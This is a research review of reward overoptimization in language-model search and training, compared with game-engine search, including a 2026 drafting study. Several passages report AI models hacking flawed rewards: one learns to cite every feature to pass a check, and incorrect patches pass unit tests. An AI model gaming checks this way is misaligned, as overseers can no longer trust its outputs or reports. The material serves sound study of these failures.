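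Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They asked how the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain, and proved for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend stopping at a K of roughly ln(pM). If p were 1%, 600 comparisons would justify choosing among about 15 answers and 300,000 comparisons among about 8,000. Nobody knows p for a real model, so these figures show only how the limit grows.

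In the experiments, the peak true reward rose in line with √ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well. Increasing M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%, so adding more data of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimize.

### When more search stops helping

Step-by-step search had a similar limit. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that beam search did better than best-of-n on harder questions and with small budgets, but worse on easier questions and with large budgets. Choosing the method by question difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation.

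Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model simply writes many independent solutions. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. The table shows the lead of beam search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models on competition problems:

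| Difficulty | Value network, 1 solution | Value network, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the value network, the program at some step held a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, then discarded all such solutions. Choosing which partial solutions to keep partly at random, with only a preference for high scores, improved this selection by up to 12 points.

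The measure favors repeated sampling because it leaves out the step of finding the one correct solution among 32. The comparison is fair where an exact check can find it, as in theorem proving. Elsewhere, the same imperfect scorer would have to choose among the 32.

The closest relative of a game engine is an AlphaZero-style search that Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, ran on Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. Each "move" was a line of text, and a value network trained on correct and incorrect solutions scored unfinished ones. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on Game24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. They also tried a second version that divides the search effort differently. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

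| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | GSM8K, new rule | Game24, AlphaZero rule | Game24, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

The main change in the new rule is sequential halving. With eight candidate lines and 24 search steps, the program gives each line one step and drops the worse half. It then gives each of the remaining four lines two steps, drops the worse half again, and gives each of the last two lines four steps. The old rule concentrated its visits on a few lines and then chose the most-visited one.

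Both versions used the same value network, so its errors can't fully explain why the old version got worse. The damage those errors do depends on how the search spreads its effort. This search explored too little, whereas UCT's worst failures, described earlier, came from exploring too evenly.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two scorers under the same beam search, using three language models and 5,975 questions. The scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which is lower when the language model assigns a text higher probability. As the search widened from one candidate per step to sixteen, accuracy with perplexity scoring stayed the same for one language model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. With the process reward model, accuracy rose for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

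Dalal and colleagues explain this with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

Δ is the difference in quality between a correct step and a wrong one, and σ is the scorer's random error. The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ = σ, and about 91 when Δ = 3σ. But the formula assumes only one candidate is correct, however many the model writes. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same and the errors were normally distributed, the top score would come from a correct candidate more often as the pool grew. Random error is therefore an unlikely reason for the lost accuracy. Scoring by perplexity probably has a systematic bias toward some wrong steps because they read smoothly.

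Wider search can also reduce the accuracy of stronger reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and of QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two, while that of two other reasoning models stayed flat or declined.

Whether a search gets worse or only stops improving depends on the task and the scorer. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, selected among candidate programs and measured true quality by running them. In a tiny programming language, selecting by running the programs raised the true score from 0.08 to 0.83 as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. When a simple learned scorer made the selection, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. In a larger language with about 10 billion possible programs, the true score levelled off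 at about 0.19 with a similar scorer, and was still improving at 4,096 candidates with a stronger one. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that the true score would collapse with the weaker scorer in this language, but reported that it did not.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. That would make the best n easy to find, but it is guaranteed only if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, a condition the theorem's statement omits. Suppose instead that answers are bad below the 50th percentile of proxy score, good from the 50th to the 99th, bad above that, and good again in the top 0.01%. The chance of returning a good answer is then 49% with one sample, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000.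 The riddle about the sponge did not meet the condition either, although averages over many prompts are much smoother.

Their remedy is to choose among the n answers at random, favoring high scores, and to tune how strongly it favors them on a sample of answers with known true rewards. When they reversed the ranking of only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, this method earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached around 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats uncertain scores pessimistically. On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising with n under this approach, but rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n.

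The problem extends to robots. According to *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), considering more candidate actions raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% when the checker was perfect. With a flawed checker, the rate in one group of tasks fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. That group is among the cases chosen because they showed the effect strongly.

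### Training on a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw more thoroughly than selection, because it trains the model to produce whatever the flaw rewards. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model against a frozen reward model, the proxy reward rose while the reward from running the code fell by 90%.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A language model has to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, and the program can identify which features of the request determined that result. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on several flawed versions of this reward.

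One version of the reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes that test, and the model learned to do so. In one late example, it named eight features when only three mattered. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the flawed reward always did worse than the exact one, but the gap varied widely.

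A reward can fail even when it gives the model nothing to exploit. Another version rewarded any explanation that stated the right decision. Nearly all of them did, so in 137 of the 150 training steps every answer scored the same and the model learned nothing.

Random mistakes did much less harm in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K. When the grader gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the model achieved 91% of the normal improvement in one run and 106% in another. When the reward checked only the format of the answer, the model learned the format almost perfectly but achieved only a third of the normal improvement in accuracy. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a model learns to use a trick when the errors systematically favour it.

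A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, states that a verifier used as a training reward must have no errors that a search can reach. Measuring agreement with human judgments on a fixed set of examples doesn't test for such errors.

### Comparing the two point by point

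A chess search that runs long enough reaches checkmates and draws, which the rules score exactly. A search over text reaches the end sooner, since a mathematical solution may have only ten or thirty steps, but this doesn't provide an exact score if the reward model has to score the finished text too. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained their value network on solutions to problems with known answers, so it learned from exact outcomes, as AlphaZero's does. When the model is given a new problem, however, there is no known answer to check against, so more search cannot correct a score that stays wrong through the last line.

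**Retraining on the optimizer's own results.** AlphaZero is trained on the games it loses by playing moves it overrates, but a frozen reward model gets no correction when it overrates an answer. Developers can partly make up for this by asking people to judge the optimized model's new answers and retraining the reward model on those judgments. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit without testing it. In their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd × ln k to the gain. In the example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 0.82 to 1.38. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for large k because the gain would grow without limit.

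Reddy and Karmakar tested retraining, using the results of running programs instead of human judgments. In each of ten rounds, a learned scorer picked 32 of 512 programs, and the researchers ran those programs and added the results to its training data. The true score of the scorer's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306, while the true score of a frozen scorer's top choice fell to 0.125. In the larger language, 300 labels on programs the scorer had picked helped more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. That advantage disappeared on real Python code, where the scorer was so weak that its choices provided little information. Retraining brought no gain with a language model as the judge, because the judge's top choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems.

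Human judgments also correct errors less reliably than game results do. A lost game counts as a loss even if nobody understands why, but a person who can't see the flaw in an answer will label it as good, and retraining on that label strengthens the error.

In the first section's example of thirty equally good moves, a second ply of search turned an overestimate of one pawn into an underestimate of 0.6 because the opponent chose the replies. A language model that searches over steps has no opponent and makes all the choices itself. If one player made both choices in the chess example, it would pick the best of 900 scores and overrate the result by 1.6 pawns. The language model's search also doesn't look for refutations of bad arguments unless the developers add a critic.

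Playing against an opponent does not guarantee that an engine's evaluation errors will be exposed. KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and exposing that error took an attacker trained to find such weaknesses. People who try to trick reward models do similar work.

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the model's KL divergence from the starting model. Game engines have no direct equivalent. The policy network steers the search toward likely moves, but its influence fades as visits accumulate. AlphaGo's policy reportedly gave Lee Sedol's wedge a probability of 1 in 10,000. An engine that settles on a move with that probability has moved 9.2 nats of KL divergence from its policy in a single choice. Best-of-n sampling would need about 27,000 answers to move that far.

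This penalty is probably the main reason language models trained on imperfect rewards usually remain usable, but it limits good discoveries as much as bad ones. Gao and colleagues found that at a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

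### Rewards that a program can check

Search in language models is much more like search in game engines when a program can check the answer. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and unit tests run code and compare its output with the expected output. Reddy and Karmakar put both in the same class as the rules of a game. Search then works as it does near the end of a chess game, because a wrong line that looks good fails when the program checks it. Repeated sampling also becomes safe, since the program can keep any answer that passes.

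In a game, winning under the rules is the goal, but a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone must still check that the statement matches the original question. If the translation into formal language accidentally introduces contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

Unit tests are easier to exploit. A program can pass eight tests by storing the eight expected outputs. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, accept at least one incorrect patch. A search that tries enough patches may find an incorrect one that passes before it finds a correct one, and training would reward both equally. Checking only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

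### A poor guide or the same mechanism?

There are good reasons to doubt that much of the evidence on engines applies to language models. Most of it comes from systems with an exact result somewhere in the loop, and a reward model trained on human preferences has none. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that visit counts in a tree of text misjudge how much the search has explored, because separate branches may follow the same line of reasoning. It adds that DeepSeek's report on R1 described difficulties with improving a model through MCTS. Language models have also never relied on step-by-step search as much as chess programs do, and most of their optimization happens in training.

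The argument for a common mechanism is that search in both games and language models selects overrated candidates. Khalaf and colleagues explain the fall in true reward by the winner's curse, and Dalal and colleagues relate it to earlier work in which tree search with learned values made decisions worse. Reddy and Karmakar looked for the cause more directly by having a language model write solutions to programming problems and then score them without running them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most overrated of 32 honest attempts scored 0.53 too high on average. When the model was told to write code that would fool the judge, the code was underrated by 0.21, mainly because most of it was correct. Variation among honest answers was enough to produce badly overrated ones, just as a chess program can reach overrated positions through ordinary legal moves.

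The second view correctly explains why optimization finds errors. It implies that systematic errors should do more damage than random ones, and that labels on the optimizer's own choices should help more than labels on random examples. Both predictions held in most of these experiments. The first view is right about how much to expect from further search. Chess programs grew stronger with almost every extra ply, but for best-of-n against a frozen reward model, the useful amount of search depends on the model. Finding that amount requires an independent measure of the true reward.

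## A 2026 experiment on a game whose outcome must be predicted

Heroes of the Storm is an online game for two teams of five players. Before each match, the teams take turns banning a total of six heroes (the characters people play) and picking ten from a pool of 90. This draft takes 16 moves and can end in about 7.2 × 10^14 match-ups. It has a game tree, with legal moves and an opponent, but the last move doesn't decide who wins because the ten people still have to play the match.

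A finished draft gives only a line-up, so a search program depends on a prediction even when it reaches the end of a draft. *The Art of Drafting* (2018) describes an MCTS program that used a learned win predictor in place of the exact result. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (2020) describes one that combined a similar predictor with an AlphaZero-style search. More search can't correct such a predictor, just as it can't correct a reward model. But a draft leads to a match with an exact result, so researchers can check the predictor against real games afterwards.

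In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) used such a game to test the common belief that a search over learned scores goes wrong mainly where training data are scarce, because the scores are least reliable there.

The predictor was trained on 1.94 million drafts from ranked games. Given the heroes, the map and the players' broad skill level, it correctly predicts the winner in 57.5% of games outside its training data. That is a small edge over a coin flip, but the result depends mostly on how the ten people play.

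The search uses the PUCT formula with c = 2. A second network, trained to imitate human drafters, chooses the opponent's moves and fills in the rest of each unfinished draft. The predictor then scores the completed draft, so every value the search backs up is a prediction. A fixed rule prevents teams that lack a healer, a frontline hero or a ranged attacker. The search used 400 visits per move, over 300,000 drafts, to train a policy network that can draft alone or guide another search.

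### How far the search went

Segan and colleagues measured how unusual a team of five heroes is by its rarest trio. They counted how often each of the team's ten trios appeared among the 3.73 million teams in the training games. Across all possible trios, the average count was about 320. They treated a team as rare if its least common trio appeared fewer than 25 times, which is true of about 5% of human teams.

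The trained drafter picked rare teams 63% of the time. Even a simple program that always takes the available hero with the highest win rate picked rare teams 81% of the time, because people seldom play the strongest heroes together.

However, the search did not go far beyond human play. Only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared in the training games, and in 70% of its rare teams, the rarest trio had appeared 10 to 24 times. The search also kept returning to the same combinations, as only 164 of the 117,480 possible trios were the rarest trio in any of its 10,833 rare teams. Deathwing with Hogger and Samuro, which had appeared 13 times in the training games, was the rarest trio in 22% of all the drafter's teams.

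### Errors on rare and common teams

To find out whether the predictor overrates rare teams, Segan and colleagues turned to 260,539 later games. They first fitted a simple model that adds up the strengths of the individual heroes, with allowances for map and skill level. Whatever the predictor adds to that sum is its estimate of how well the heroes work together. They then measured how much of this combination value showed up in results:

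log-odds of winning = log-odds from the simple model + α + β × predicted combination value

The combination value is the predictor's log-odds minus the simple model's, where the log-odds of a chance p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If β is 1, the predicted values are the right size. Suppose a team's chance of winning is 50% under the simple model and 55% under the predictor. With β = 0.9 and α = 0, such teams win 54.5% of their games.

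β was 0.92 for rare teams and 0.87 for common ones, so the predictor exaggerated combination values by about 10% in both groups. Six other measures of rarity gave no significant sign of more exaggeration on rare teams. The same was true of a predictor trained only on games that ended a year before the test period, with β at 1.08 for rare teams and 1.00 for common ones.

β can miss an error that affects all rare teams equally, because α absorbs it, and there are signs of one. Teams whose rarest trio had appeared only one to four times did about 1.8 points worse than expected, where a point is one percentage point of win probability. In Quick Match, a mode without a draft, rare teams fell about 1.0 point short. Segan and colleagues estimate that the ranked games leave room for at most about 2 points of extra overrating on rare teams.

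The clearest error was in the 10% of teams with the highest predicted combination value. Their results fell short of the prediction by 1.45 points (±0.95) for rare teams and 1.44 points (±0.23) for common ones. This is the optimizer's curse, and avoiding rare teams wouldn't remove it. However, the figure for rare teams is much less certain, and the predictor trained on year-old data showed no such shortfall.

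The search's own teams were less extreme. Their predicted combination value was about 2 points, compared with 10 for the top human teams, so most of their advantage presumably came from individually strong heroes. The fitted formula implies that the predictor did not overrate them.

### Simulated worlds with known values

Few people play the teams the search picks, so real games provide little evidence of how good those teams are. Segan and colleagues therefore built simulated worlds in which every team has a known true value. Each world is a complete set of effects for heroes, pairs, trios and match-ups between opposing heroes, drawn at random from the range that fits the logged games.

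They then replaced the predictor with the world's true values and left the search and its number of visits unchanged. This made the search's teams 1.6 points better on average over ten worlds, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.6. The gain was zero in worlds drawn from the predictor's own type of network, so the estimate depends on the form assumed for the true values.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the search overrated the teams it chose. They simulated new results for the logged games, trained a new predictor on those results and used it to search. The chosen teams' predicted win rates averaged 0.6 points below their true win rates in the simulation, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above.

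Even when the search does not overrate the team it chooses, it can miss better teams that the predictor underrates. The usual overestimate did not appear in this search, possibly because training pulls scores for little-known combinations toward the average, which is roughly the adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend.

### What it costs to stay near the data

A support floor is a rule that keeps a program close to its training data. Here it forbade any pick that completed a trio with fewer than 25 appearances, unless every legal pick would do so. It cut the share of rare teams from 63% to 0.8%, but made the drafter 2.6 points weaker in the simulated worlds. Even a search that used the true values lost 3.0 points under the floor, because the floor removes many good teams. With a threshold of 10 appearances, the loss was only 0.6 points, but the drafts hardly changed. With a threshold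 of 200, the loss was 6.0 points.

The floor would make up for the points it loses if the predictor overrated rare teams enough. It replaces about 62 of every 100 teams, so each point of overrating should recover roughly 0.6 points. By that estimate, the floor breaks even when the overrating is a little over 4 points. In the simulations it breaks even at about 4.5 points, more than twice the largest overrating consistent with the real games.

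Much of the cost came from adding the floor after training. The policy network had learned to build teams around trios that the floor forbids, and had never learned to make good second choices. Segan and colleagues therefore trained eight drafters with the floor inside the search and compared them with eight ordinary ones:

| Drafter | Strength compared with the ordinary drafter, in points | Rare teams |
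|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with floor | −2.6 | 0.8% |
| Trained under the floor, playing without it | +1.6 | 45% |
| Trained under the floor, playing with it | +0.5 | 0.3% |
| The same, with 200 visits of search per move | +0.8 | 0.3% |

The drafters trained under the floor lost 1.1 points because of it, and each of the eight lost less than any of the ordinary drafters did. They started 1.6 points stronger, so they still came out slightly ahead. The intervals for the last two rows include zero, so the floor caused no measurable net loss. But in worlds drawn from the predictor's own type of network, the drafter in the last row was about 0.4 points weaker than the ordinary one.

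An uncertainty penalty was less useful. The researchers trained 20 predictors and scored each team by the average of their predictions minus one or two standard deviations. Without the rule about healers and other roles, the penalty barely changed the share of the search's teams that were rare, which was 71% before and 71% to 72% after. It also lowered the result by about 0.2 points, though the interval includes zero.

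Subtracting one standard deviation probably changed so little because it lowered the scores of the search's drafts by only about 0.4 to 0.8 points more than that of a typical human draft. The published variances give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for a typical human draft and between 2.4 and 2.8 for the search's drafts.

### Pessimistic offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on a fixed log of past decisions, without new games. Its usual protection against overrated choices is pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as subtracting a penalty where estimates are uncertain. This keeps the program away from choices that the log covers poorly, even if some of them are good. In return, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the program can compete with any strategy that the log covers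 well.

Segan and colleagues tested four such methods. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) stayed fairly close to human drafts. In the settings they compared, 14% of CQL's teams and 23% of IQL's were rare. Both methods were about 19 points weaker than the ordinary search-trained drafter in the simulated worlds. Mildly conservative Q-learning doesn't pull the program toward the logged moves, and 92% of its teams were rare. A version of CQL that penalizes only high values drafted rare teams 66% of the time and was about 13 points weaker than the search-trained drafter.

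Pessimism itself probably accounts for only part of these losses, because the methods also had poorer estimates of each move's value. They learned these values directly from the result of the game, which is a very weak signal. Even without a penalty, the network ranked a move from a won game above one from a lost game only 52.4% of the time.

Other evidence also suggests that pessimism isn't always necessary. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) matched leading pessimistic methods on standard benchmarks without using a penalty. They trained a program across many models of the environment that fit the data, so it could adapt to whichever was most accurate. On realistic tasks, their method did best when the logged decisions were poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage.

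### When results leak into the predictor

The same kind of search did overoptimize when the predictor was badly built. The predictor's inputs include past win rates for heroes and combinations. If these win rates include the game being predicted, they leak part of its result to the predictor. In the main study, Segan and colleagues avoided this by calculating each training game's inputs from other games.

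In a control experiment, the researchers let the results leak into a predictor trained on 119,000 games. It scored 67.8% on its own validation games but only 53.3% on properly separate ones. With more search, the win rate it predicted for the drafts chosen using it rose to 94%. Independent predictors trained on separate games estimated the win rate of those drafts at 61% after 4,096 search visits and no higher after 16,384.

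Training against a leaky predictor did more damage. In one experiment, raising search from 200 to 800 visits per move lowered the independent estimate from 68.6% to 60.7%. The share of teams with missing or badly duplicated roles rose from 27% to 75%. Four predictors trained on the same leaked statistics agreed closely, so checking for disagreement among them did little to reveal the problem.

### Where thin data may still matter

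All the real-game tests cover teams that people chose. People may play a rare trio only when it suits the map or the rest of the team, while the search may use it when it doesn't. The simulated worlds don't fully solve this problem. When the researchers refitted their statistical model to results from known worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true value for 89% to 90% of human teams but only 63% to 89% of teams chosen by the search. The uncertainty about the search's teams is therefore larger than the simulations indicate. The drafter also depends on a few trios, many of them seen about a dozen times, which adds to the problem.

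Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that good accuracy on past decisions can be misleading. They simulated a program for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. A bias that is small on past data can grow when a program makes choices that differ from those in the data.

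Human experts could not settle the question for drafting. Nine highly ranked players compared pairs of machine-made drafts and agreed with the predictors 50% of the time. They also did no better than chance at picking the winners of real games played above the lowest skill level. Segan and colleagues are now running a test based on the results of games played with recommended teams.

*Drafting for the Players* (Segan, Pysher and Lipson, 2026), a follow-up study, found a weakness that hero trios don't reveal. Adding each player's history to the predictor raised its accuracy on later games from 57.2% to 62.7%. On heroes they have never played, experienced players do about 7 points worse than the hero-only predictor's estimate. The hero-only search gave 18.5% of players a hero they had never played, compared with 2.3% for human teams under the same rule for assigning heroes to players. This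 search was no better than a program that looked only one pick ahead, judged by how the players later performed on their assigned heroes. Here the search did go wrong where there was little data, because the predictor had no information about who would play each hero.

A search can also go much further from its data than this one did. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. A learned model estimates a wing's performance in about a second, while a full airflow simulation averages 30 processor-core hours. The learned model was trained only on wings whose simulations had succeeded, and it often gave high scores to designs for which the simulation failed. Of 6,629 requests for a simulation, 4,009 returned no valid score.

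Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict these failures. The classifiers ranked a failing wing as riskier than a successful one 65% to 71% of the time on known designs, but 41% to 75% of the time on the optimizers' proposals. Some failures came from the simulation rather than the wing. When the researchers changed one setting, 605 of 1,913 designs that had failed at an early stage passed that stage. The drafting search almost never used a trio that people had not already tried, so its results provide little evidence of how well a predictor would work on inputs as far from its training data as the optimizers' proposals were.
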